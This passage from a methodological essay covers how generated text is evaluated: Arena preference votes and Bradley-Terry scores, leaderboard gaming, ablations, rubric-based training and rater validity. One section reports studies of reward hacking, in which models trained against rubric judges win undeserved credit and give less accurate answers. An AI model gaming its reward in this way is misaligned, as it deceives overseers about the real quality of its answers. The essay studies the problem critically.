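Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed asking raters about whole systems instead. Each rater reads several texts from both systems, then estimates the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. The researchers check whether the average estimate differs reliably from 50%. Raters can decide for themselves how heavily to count one terrible text.

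Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested both approaches with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. From earlier research, they expected five results: each model would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and raters would be indifferent between people and the largest model. Answers to the new question matched all five expectations, while averaged ratings matched two.

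That comparison probably overstates the advantage. In two of the three failures, the averages favoured the larger model as expected, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the third, raters preferred the largest GPT-3 to the human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat this as a likely error because an earlier study, by Clark and colleagues, had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. But people who can't tell two kinds of text apart may still prefer one of them, as readers of AI poems did in Porter and Machery's experiments. The averaged ratings may therefore have been right about that pair.

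The new question also doesn't define "better writer" or measure how much better one system is than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky deliberately let raters decide what "better writer" means, because they think there is no standard way to combine separate qualities into an overall preference. They accept not measuring the size of the difference in order to have a method that works for open-ended writing.

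### From votes to a ranking

Choosing between pairs of texts, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky described as a method in decline, soon became the best-known way to compare language models, mainly because of Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

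Chiang and colleagues chose this format because anyone can say which answer they prefer, whereas such a large group of strangers would never apply a grading rubric consistently. By June 2026, the site, now called Arena, had collected more than 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major lab used the leaderboard.

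Developers also train models on such choices. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) traces the practice of comparing language models' answers to InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In this kind of training, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For these models, asking raters which answer they prefer does match the training method.

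To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each system one score. If system A has score *a* and system B has score *b*, the probability that A wins a vote between them is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely.

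Suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 75 of 100, but nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) that A beats B and 3 (75 to 25) that B beats C. The model multiplies these to get odds of 4.5 that A beats C. If we set C's score at 0, B's is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and A's is the logarithm of 4.5, about 1.50. From A's and C's scores, the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of beating C. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without pairing each one with every other, and a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

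Arena then converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the top two models had 1507 and 1505 points in the week to 6 September 2026, with margins of error of 5 and 4. All of the top ten had at least 1492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52 percent of votes, so voters preferred the first model to the tenth only slightly more often than not.

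The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the decisive votes between them, although their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

The theory of choice probably explains this. People who compare two recordings of the same piece notice the few details that differ, and mostly agree on which they prefer. When they compare either recording with a different kind of music, their choice depends more on taste.

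Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters little to someone choosing a model from it. It matters more to a team comparing a generator with a slightly altered version of itself. That team should count the direct votes between the two versions instead of relying on the difference in their scores.

### What the votes measure

Arena's voters don't have to say why they prefer an answer. One may reward a correct calculation and another a friendly tone, and Arena combines their votes into a single score. The construct behind that score is defined only as what these voters preferred.

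The score also depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won on 97 percent of prompts about programming games in Python, but on 53 percent of those about films. Poetry made up about 1 percent of all prompts, so a model's overall rank is very weak evidence of how well it writes poetry.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students judge some of the same pairs of answers, looking up facts as they went. Every pair compared GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time, which Chiang and colleagues consider good. But nearly everyone chose GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. If we ignore ties, judges who picked it at the same rates but otherwise at random would have agreed 67 to 75 percent of the time. One student agreed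 with the voters no more often than that on the pairs with Llama, one of the weaker models. The check shows that voters and students favoured the same model, but it is weak evidence that they judged individual answers alike.

Defenders of preference voting can reply that no rubric would capture what people want from a general assistant. The voting site, then called LMArena, described preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and as essential to building better AI. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their voters are mostly enthusiasts and researchers, and that their study covers helpfulness but not safety. They planned separate leaderboards by topic, which would deal with the mix of prompts, but a vote for a sonnet would still not show whether the voter had noticed its metre.

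Messick argued that validity belongs to an interpretation. The claim "These visitors preferred A's answers" needs little support beyond the votes, but "A is the better model" goes well beyond them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) objects that preference votes mostly reward answers that seem helpful, and are a weak check on whether those answers are correct, honest or safe.

Competition between companies has made the broader interpretation harder to defend. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. That difference is well within the margin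 of error, which is why a company with more entries has an advantage. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but the demonstration doesn't depend on their motives.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Arena. On a test of Arena-style requests, the model won 23.5 percent of comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mixture, but it improved little on other tasks. A high Arena score may therefore partly reflect practice with the kind of request that Arena's visitors make.

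Close scores are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes was enough to change which model came first. This matters only to people who care which model is first, and it is to be expected when two points separate the top two.

Preference votes do have one clear advantage over ratings, because they can stay stable when people's idea of an acceptable answer changes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, probably because people had got used to better models.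 Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024.

The vote records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues could control for the prompts only through labels such as language and difficulty. If they are right, a fluency score of 3.8 from 2023 isn't comparable with a 3.8 from 2026. A team that needs absolute ratings can guard against this by having its raters also judge the same older texts in every study. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models in this way, most of the drift disappeared.

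### Helping someone do a task

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, has long argued that researchers should find out what happens when people use a system. In *We should evaluate real-world impact!*, Reiter (2023) contrasts this with asking people "whether they like what they see". In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter (2025) defines impact as a change in key performance indicators that results from using a deployed system. These are the figures an organisation uses to judge its success, such as a shop's sales or a clinic's cure rate. Reiter found that only 0.1 percent of papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, included such an evaluation.

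A 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, which Reiter describes, shows why judging the text alone may not be enough. Language models did well on medical scenarios when the researchers gave them the full description, or when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described the situation in a confused way. An expert who rated only the answers to the full descriptions would have approved of a system that helped ordinary users much less. *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025) cites several other studies in which judging output alone did not predict how well a system worked in practice.

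Rare failures are a further reason to look beyond preferences. Reiter notes that a medical system that gives harmful advice 0.1 percent of the time is unacceptable, even if the rest of its advice is good. Such a system could easily win most votes against a safer but duller rival. A study of real use might also miss these failures, because it might need thousands of patients for a few to occur. Reiter therefore treats safety as a separate kind of evaluation that has to search for the worst cases.

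The main objection to measuring impact is the money and time it takes. The team needs a working product, an organisation willing to use it and enough time for the effects to appear, by which point newer models may have replaced the one under test. Reiter thinks most evaluations will still use cheaper methods in 2036, but he hopes a significant number will measure impact. He also lists several designs besides randomised trials, including before-and-after comparisons. These can cost less, but they provide weaker evidence because something else may have caused the change. For example, if card sales rise after a publisher adopts a new verse generator, the cause may be Valentine's Day.

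Some tests fall between a rating and a full trial. Clark and colleagues recommend tests that give people a reason to read carefully, such as judging whether advice is helpful or writing a story with the system's suggestions. A team can run these without a commercial partner, although volunteers who write a story for a study may not behave like people who write for themselves.

A performance indicator can also be a poor measure of usefulness. A chatbot's users may spend longer on the site because its answers are rambling, and a company that measures time on the site would count this as a success. Choosing an indicator needs as much justification as choosing a question for raters. For some texts, such as sonnets, it is hard to name an indicator because most people don't read them to complete a task.

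When a text has a practical purpose, Reiter's approach is closer to Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's than it first appears. In both, the indicator should come from the system's purpose, or problem definition. The approaches differ on the method, which Reiter's measure of success leaves out.

### Claims that need no match to the method

Suppose the card publisher is comparing sonnet generators A and B. It can support several claims without knowing how either one works:

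| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Customers prefer A's sonnets | Blind votes by customers on sonnets about the same subjects |
| Customers can't tell A's sonnets from human ones | A human-or-machine test against poems of the standard the publisher would otherwise buy |
| A's sonnets sell more cards | Sales from shops assigned at random to stock A's cards or B's |
| A keeps to iambic pentameter more often | A count of misplaced stresses, or ratings of metre by people who can hear it |

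For the first three claims, the publisher doesn't have to ask about metre or even define a good sonnet. The fourth claim is about metre, so it does require a question about metre, and would even if A were a general-purpose model with no metre component.

The developers of A may want to claim more, for instance that customers prefer it because of its metre filter. The evidence in the table would not establish that without an ablation.

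## Whether a rating can show that the method worked

The developers of a sonnet generator can claim that its sonnets are good, or that their metre filter made the sonnets good. Papers often conflate these claims because they present the high rating alongside the new component. To show that the sonnets are good, a team needs suitable readers and questions that match its problem definition, regardless of how the program works. The claim about the filter is causal, so the team needs an ablation and a question about something the filter was meant to change.

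Questions therefore need to match the method mainly when a paper makes claims about the method. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar are right that a team can't say whether its method works without such questions. They also argue that the results of a mismatched evaluation can hardly be credited to the method and must come from something else, such as the training data or a small sample. For this stronger claim, they draw on earlier work about luck and readers' generosity.

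### Features that appear by luck

*Template-Free Construction of Poems with Thematic Cohesion and Enjambment* (Gervás, 2017) presents SPAR, a program that writes rhyming sonnets in Spanish. Gervás designed it to keep to a theme and to produce enjambment, in which a sentence runs on past the end of a line. Any other poetic feature, such as a metaphor, appears "strictly by serendipity", he writes, so the developer gets no credit for it. He also doesn't consider the lack of such a feature a shortcoming.

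Many poetry generators fill in templates from existing poems, which makes it hard to tell what the program contributed. The Finnish program of 2012, for example, replaced words in existing stanzas, so any enjambment came from the originals. Gervás's program SPAR instead learned which words follow one another from adventure novels such as *Tarzan of the Apes*. Gervás left poetry out of this collection so that nobody could attribute the qualities of SPAR's poems to poems it had learned from.

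Gervás scored enjambment as ten times the share of line breaks that a sentence could run across. SPAR got 4.8, the Finnish program 2.0, and a sample of 16th-century sonnets 8.8. SPAR's poems have some enjambment, but the scores don't show how much of it came from the rule SPAR uses to join lines. Lines placed together without that rule would sometimes make a grammatical sentence by chance, and he doesn't report how often.

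The poems are also full of monkeys, bears and wolves, which come from the novels. Gervás calls these recurring animals part of the system's voice. By his own rule, the system should get no credit for them, since nobody designed this feature. But he has a point, because we count a human poet's reading as part of what makes the poet distinctive. If we do the same for a program, its training text is part of the system.

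"Serendipity" is also a poor name for an unmodelled feature that appears reliably. Luck can explain a high score on ten poems, but if one version of a program writes more vivid poems than another across hundreds of subjects, something in that version is causing the difference, whether or not its developers planned it.

### Meaning that readers supply

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite a 2016 chapter by Tony Veale to argue that people read more into a program's output than the program put into it. Veale tested this in *Game of Tropes* with two programs that posted metaphors on Twitter. MetaphorMinute put mostly random words into a fixed pattern, producing lines like "a haiku is a tonsil: peachblow yet snail-paced". MetaphorMagnet built its metaphors from a store of facts and stereotypes. One of its tweets contrasted freedom as a detailed recipe with freedom as a vague dream.

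Crowdworkers rated 60 tweets from MetaphorMagnet and 60 from MetaphorMinute without knowing that programs had written them. They placed about 75 percent of MetaphorMagnet's tweets in the upper half of the comprehensibility scale, along with 54 percent of MetaphorMinute's, even though MetaphorMinute's tweets had no intended meaning.

Veale calls this a placebo effect. Patients who take a dummy pill often improve, so researchers credit a drug only with the improvement beyond that. If Veale had tested MetaphorMagnet alone, its store of knowledge would have seemed responsible for the whole 75 percent, even though random words could achieve most of it.

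In another experiment, Veale removed the two key descriptive words from each tweet and asked people to pick the missing pair from five options. Most people chose correctly for 78 percent of MetaphorMagnet's tweets and for none of MetaphorMinute's. Asking people to recover what a tweet said showed a much larger difference between the programs than the moderate one found by asking whether it seemed comprehensible.

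Neither experiment isolates the effect of the knowledge, because the programs also differ in vocabulary and sentence patterns. The fill-in test may also inflate MetaphorMagnet's score, since people can match "detailed" with "recipe" and "vague" with "dream" without working out what the tweet means about freedom. A better control would be MetaphorMagnet's sentence patterns filled with random words.

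### Separating the data from the constraint

In their survey of creative systems, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar argue that a neural model trained on jokes will learn to produce jokes without necessarily having any internal representation of humour. They say the humour then comes from the data and the reader's perception, not from the method.

If a team has designed a new kind of network, high ratings for funniness don't show that the design worked, because an older network trained on the same jokes might be just as funny. This objection doesn't apply to a team whose contribution was to collect and select the jokes, because the data is its method and it was aiming for funnier output. Ratings can't show whether the model represents humour internally.

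Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also say that once a team has stated its goals clearly, it can easily see how much of the result to attribute to the method and how much to the training data. I think this is too optimistic. Clear goals help the team decide what to ask, but to separate the two effects it has to change either the method or the training data while keeping the other fixed.

Suppose a team trains one language model on poetry and another on general text, and runs each with a metre filter on and off. Raters score the fluency of all four sets of poems from 1 to 5. These numbers are invented:

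| Training text | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| General text | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Training on poetry raises fluency by 1.1 and the filter lowers it by 0.1, whether each is used alone or with the other. The full system, with both, scores 4.2, and the baseline, with neither, scores 3.2. A team that tested only these two might well credit its new filter with the gain of 1.0, all of which comes from the poetry.

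The team would need a large study to be sure of a drop as small as 0.1. Suppose it generates two poems on each subject, one with the filter on and one with it off, and the differences within these pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 50 subjects, the standard error of the average difference is 0.8/√50, or about 0.11, which is larger than the drop itself. For the drop to reach two standard errors, the team would need 256 subjects, or 512 poems. That is three times the median number of texts that Mei and colleagues found in recent evaluations.

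Now suppose a specialist also counts the lines that are in metre:

| Training text | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 92% | 60% |
| General text | 90% | 15% |

By this measure the filter is a clear success. It adds 75 percentage points for the model trained on general text but only 32 for the model trained on poetry, which had already learned some metre. The size of the filter's contribution therefore depends on the model it is added to.

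So a matching question isn't enough to show that the method deserves credit for a high score. The *Deep-speare* system scored high for metre, but a plain language model scored almost as well, so little of that score can be credited to the metre component. A mismatched question can still be useful. Fluency ratings can't show whether the filter keeps the metre, but they do show that it reduces fluency, which the team should want to know.

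### An effect that nobody modelled

*No Time Like the Present* (Alnajjar, Leppänen and Toivonen, 2019) gives a real example of such an effect. The researchers started with Valtteri, a program that wrote plain news about Finland's 2017 municipal elections, and tried to make its headlines more colourful. One method put a well-known phrase before the headline, as in "The Transporter: Second largest gains for The Christian Democrats in Rovaniemi". The other inserted a figurative comparison, so that the Green League became "the lovely god".

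They took 100 headlines and had ten crowdworkers judge the original and both altered versions of each. The judges responded to six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The average scores for five of them were:

| The headline is ... | Original | With phrase | With comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Grammatical | 3.80 | 3.71 | 3.65 |
| Catchy | 3.31 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
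| Creative | 3.18 | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| Possibly offensive | 2.46 | 2.61 | 2.83 |

The methods made the headlines slightly more creative, as intended, but the changes in catchiness were too small to be statistically significant. The comparisons had a larger effect on offensiveness, which nobody had modelled, than on any of the other five statements. The average offensiveness score stayed below the neutral score of 3, so most of these headlines weren't seriously offensive.

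Hämäläinen and Alnajjar rightly cite this study as evidence that people see things in a text that the system never modelled. But the study doesn't support the further claim that the method wasn't responsible for the rise in offensiveness. The versions of each headline differed only in what the methods had added, so the additions caused the rise.

Alnajjar and colleagues could explain why some headlines were offensive. The method compares a party to a common noun, and after a bad election result it looks for a noun with negative associations. One of the two most offensive headlines was "No seats for The Christian Democrats, the thief, in Nousiainen". They suggested comparing the event to something instead of the party, or filtering out risky words. The developers therefore learned how to improve the system from a question about a quality it doesn't model, which Hämäläinen and Alnajjar doubt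 is possible.

A team can't ask about every possible side effect, but it can look for the ones its design makes likely, such as offence from a program that calls political parties names. It can also ask raters an open question about anything they disliked. Under Gervás's rule, an unmodelled fault would not count as a failure. That may be a fair way to assess an engineering experiment, but it doesn't help a newspaper decide whether to print the headlines.

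### What counts as the method

With older programs, it was usually clear what the developers had built. A team using a large language model starts with a system that can already write, and changes it. The method is that change, and the right comparison depends on what it was.

If the team wrote a prompt, it should compare that prompt with a plainer one on the same model. Comparing its prompt on a new model with someone else's on an old one mostly measures the difference between the models. If the team fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further on chosen examples), then beating the original model shows that the tuning helped. It doesn't show that those examples were needed, since any collection of good writing might have worked as well. If the team constrained decoding, it can compare the model's output with and without the constraint.

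Many systems combine several changes. *PoeLM* (2022) says that earlier generators of formal verse mostly learned from existing poems and often also imposed metre or rhyme while writing. As in the invented example, comparing such a system with a general language model doesn't separate the effect of the poems from that of the constraint. *PoeLM* aimed to avoid training on poems because they are hard to obtain for most languages. Leaving them out also makes it easier to see what controlling the form contributes.

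*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its system learns a library of writing skills from novels and uses them to write drama scripts. Five readers compared scripts written with the trained library and with an empty one, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained version in 49 of 75 judgements. Only the learned skills differed between the two versions, so this is fairly good evidence that the skills helped. But two of the five readers had co-written the paper and might have recognised their system's style. The professional screenwriter among the readers also preferred the trained version to a human original in 9 of 15 pairs, which is too close to an even split to show that the system's scripts were better than the human ones.

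The readers gave an overall preference and didn't have to say whether a script used any particular skill. Asking for an overall preference was right for a claim that the library makes scripts better. To claim that readers preferred the scripts because of, say, sharper dialogue, the researchers would also need to ask about dialogue and remove only the dialogue skills from the library.

### When the training rubric is also the test

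A question can also match the method too closely. Suppose the metre filter looks up stresses in a pronouncing dictionary, and the team then counts metrical errors with the same dictionary. The poems will get a perfect score however they sound, because the count will repeat the filter's mistakes. If the dictionary lists only the noun "REcord", for example, the filter will misplace the verb "reCORD" and the count will mark it as correct.

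Some developers now train language models with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and this can lead to the same mistake. An LLM judge scores the model's attempts against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the developers evaluate the finished model with the same rubric, the questions match the method, but a high score shows only that the model learned to satisfy the rubric.

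An evaluation can still be circular when people do the rating. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used one 21-item rubric both to improve its system and as the form on which people rated simulated consultations. The raters didn't know which consultations came from the AI, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't remove the circularity, because the raters used the same rubric and some of the system's rules correspond directly to items on it. The human audiologists presumably hadn't prepared with the rubric, so the comparison may have favoured the system.

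*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used medical and science questions to study two ways that training a model on rubric scores can go wrong. One is that the judge applies the rubric badly. With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

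The other problem, which a better judge can't fix, is that the rubric leaves something out. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All of these judges were language models, so the study doesn't show what people would have preferred.

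*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found much the same in clinical consultation. The trained model covered more of the points in the rubric, but its answers became much less appropriate, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. In writing and dialogue, however, such judges preferred the trained model. A circular evaluation can therefore happen to reach the right conclusion, but we can't tell from the rubric score alone when it has.

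For stories, there is also some evidence from human readers. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a rubric that rewards six qualities, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and penalises ten faults. They had to add a penalty for overwrought language because models optimised for the good qualities began to write purple prose. Shorter stories also got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences that could contain faults.

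Rajendhran and colleagues then tested the model in several other ways, including with rubrics not used in training. The head-to-head rankings were less independent than some of the other tests, because they used Gemini 3 Flash, which had also judged the stories during training. But in a blinded comparison, human readers also clearly preferred the trained model's stories to the original's, and most often praised their atmosphere, voice and scenes. This is good evidence that the training improved the stories in ways people notice.

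A good rating doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Besides the rubric, the training included a human-written story alongside each group of the model's own attempts, as an example of better writing. To test what these stories contributed, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a matching model without them. They also trained one directly on the human stories, with no rubric. Comparing all of these versions, preferably with human readers, can show how much each part contributed.

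*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) combined a controlled comparison with independent scoring, though for question answering rather than literary writing. It kept the model, data and computing power fixed and changed only the reward. Two judges from other model families then scored the answers without the rubric. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average in one setting from 0.743 to 0.755 out of 1, which is a small gain but one measured separately from the training score.

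Human readers are expensive, so most such checks use language models, which may favor the same kinds of writing as the training judge. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that model ratings agree well with human ratings when they rank whole systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. A training reward depends on scores for individual stories, so a judge that ranks systems well may still provide a poor reward.

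A judge may also be suitable for testing one claim but not another. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method for evaluating stories and found it 94 percent accurate at choosing between two machine-written stories, but only 54 percent accurate when one was written by a person. A team could reasonably use it to check whether a new training method had improved its model, but not to claim that the model now writes as well as people.

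How researchers check a judge against people also matters. In *R2-Write* (2026), three human experts reviewed the scores that language models had given to creative writing and agreed with them about 89 percent of the time. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because the experts saw the models' scores and reasoning first, and it is easier to accept a plausible 7 than to arrive at it independently.

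*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows how much a rubric can differ from expert standards. Its first rubrics gave expert academic writing an average of 3.4 and a model's imitation 7.6. They rewarded the model for restating material from across the paper and penalized the experts for deliberately leaving out details. After several rounds of automatic revision to the rubrics, the experts scored 5.0 and the model 2.7.

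That is a more believable ranking, but the researchers revised the rubric to identify expert writing, so the new scores aren't independent evidence that it measures quality. It might instead be detecting signs of machine authorship. To find out, the researchers could train a model on the revised rubric and ask experts who have never seen the rubric to compare the model's writing from before and after training.

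## Whether raters judge the quality they are asked about

Suppose a team follows Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's advice. It wants to generate more creative stories, builds a component for that purpose, and asks raters, "How creative is this story?" The question matches both the problem definition and the method. The raters may still be judging something else, such as how smoothly the story reads, and the team won't know unless it checks.

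### Questions as untested instruments

Social scientists don't trust a question until they have evidence of what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this standard to software that scores people. One of their examples is a type of program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Nobody can directly observe how much care a patient needs, so the program predicts the cost of that patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with similar needs. The program therefore chose too few Black patients, however well it predicted costs.

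Similarly, an average creativity rating may accurately record raters' answers but be a poor guide to which stories are creative.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI. They distinguish four levels, which for the story team might be:

1. The background concept, which is everything people mean by "creative".
2. The systematised concept, which is an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The team might decide that a story is creative if its events are unusual for the subject and readers still find them fitting.
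3. The instrument, which includes the wording of the question, the choice of raters and the rule for combining their answers.
4. The measurements, which are the scores.

People can argue about the definition without knowing any statistics, so novelists and readers can take part. Whether the instrument captures the definition is a separate question that takes evidence to settle. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument without first defining the concept precisely. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of whether language models stereotype people. Both define a stereotype loosely, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of one. Those ideas could conflict, for instance over whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

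Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's advice and the QCET taxonomy both help a team define a vague word and turn the definition into a question, but neither tests whether raters' answers reflect that definition.

Wallach and colleagues expect the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this isn't good enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. A small team comparing two story generators may not find that persuasive, since a full validation study could cost more than the evaluation itself. But some checks cost little, including Campbell and Fiske's test.

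### Telling two qualities apart

The test needs at least two qualities and two ways of measuring each. In this invented example, a team collects 100 short stories from several generators. One group of raters scores each story from 1 to 5 for fluency and for creativity. Another group sees the stories in pairs and chooses the more fluent one and the more creative one, and a story's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Every story now has four scores, which correlate as follows:

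| | Fluency, scale | Creativity, scale | Fluency, choice | Creativity, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, scale | (0.88) | | | |
| Creativity, scale | 0.80 | (0.86) | | |
| Fluency, choice | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.87) | |
| Creativity, choice | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | (0.85) |

The reliabilities, in brackets, are high, so similar raters would give much the same scores again. A team that checked only reliability would find no problem.

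The rest of the table shows that the questions failed to separate fluency from creativity. The two measures of fluency correlate at only 0.35, so each accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Fluency and creativity scores from the same format correlate at 0.80, which corresponds to 64 percent. A story's score depends far more on which group judged it, and in which format, than on which quality the question named. Scores on the fluency scale also predict people's choices about creativity (0.30) almost as well as their choices about fluency (0.35). The team therefore can't claim that its component made the stories more creative rather than more fluent.

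Each rater may have formed one overall impression of a story and used it to answer both questions, which would explain the 0.80. That impression may have depended on different things in the two formats, such as polish when raters saw one story and length when they saw two. It is less likely that the fluent stories really were the creative ones. That would also explain the 0.80, but both formats should then have favoured the same stories, and the correlations between formats would be high as well.

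If the questions had measured the qualities they asked about, the table might have shown correlations of 0.70 between ratings of the same quality in different formats and 0.40 between ratings of different qualities in the same format.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, ran this test on SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. Three experts had each scored 1,700 summaries by 17 systems for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a separate method. Their table gives these ranges:

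| Quality | Correlation between experts on this quality | Correlation with the same expert's relevance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Consistency | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.30 to 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

The consistency ratings pass this test, but Xiao and colleagues found that experts barely separated coherence from relevance, and suggest that the experts may have been rating the same quality under both names.

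The problem looks even worse for fluency. One expert's fluency scores correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other two experts' fluency scores, but at 0.74 and 0.72 with their relevance scores. With only 17 systems, some of these gaps may be due to chance, and a system that writes well may also choose relevant content. But if all three experts had meant the same thing by fluency, we would expect the correlations with the others' fluency scores to be the higher ones.

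Xiao and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden qualities that could explain a larger set of scores. A model with four separate qualities fitted the experts' ratings well, so the experts weren't just giving one score four times, but some of the four qualities were highly correlated. The ratings for each quality therefore contain some information about that quality and a good deal about the others. Developers who test a new fluency metric against SummEval's fluency ratings are partly testing it against the other qualities too.

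### Asking about one quality at a time

If raters carry an impression from one question to the next, one remedy is to give the questions to different people. *RankME* (2018) tried this with three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Crowdworkers judged 100 outputs from each system for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. In one setup, the same worker answered all three questions with the data in view. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness didn't see the data.

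The study also compared three ways for workers to answer: a six-point scale, magnitude estimation, and RankME. In magnitude estimation, a worker gives a sentence twice the score of a reference sentence if it seems twice as good. In RankME, workers do this for several outputs side by side.

| Qualities compared | Way of answering | Asked together | Asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
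| | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |

*RankME* concludes that asking about each criterion separately minimises the correlation between criteria, but only the top half of the table supports this. The correlation between informativeness and quality rose with every answering method, which the study attributes to both sets of workers having seen the data. If so, what workers could see may have mattered more than whether they answered one question or three. The study changed both at once, so separating the two effects would have required another group that judged naturalness separately but with the data in view.

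A correlation of zero is also suspiciously low. Workers were supposed to consider grammar and fluency when rating quality, so the quality scores should have correlated somewhat with the naturalness scores. Perhaps the workers rating quality mainly checked the facts. Or perhaps the three systems wrote about equally naturally, since none of the methods could clearly rank them on naturalness.

Noisy ratings can also produce low correlations. When workers judged naturalness separately on the six-point scale, their agreement was only 0.12 (1 is perfect), and scores that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. Agreement rose to 0.42 with RankME, so noise is a weaker explanation for low correlations there.

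*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) also had raters judge qualities separately when comparing 20 systems and a baseline. But researchers still combine qualities. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) asked for a single quality score based on how "human-like, fluent, and coherent" a text seemed, and told raters to consider English natural as long as it was grammatical. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had raters make a single choice of which excerpt was better in fluency, naturalness and coherence. The excerpts were 35 words long, and the paper acknowledges that raters couldn't judge coherence over a longer stretch. A combined question like this can show which text makes the better first impression, but it can't support a claim about coherence.

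### How style affects other judgements

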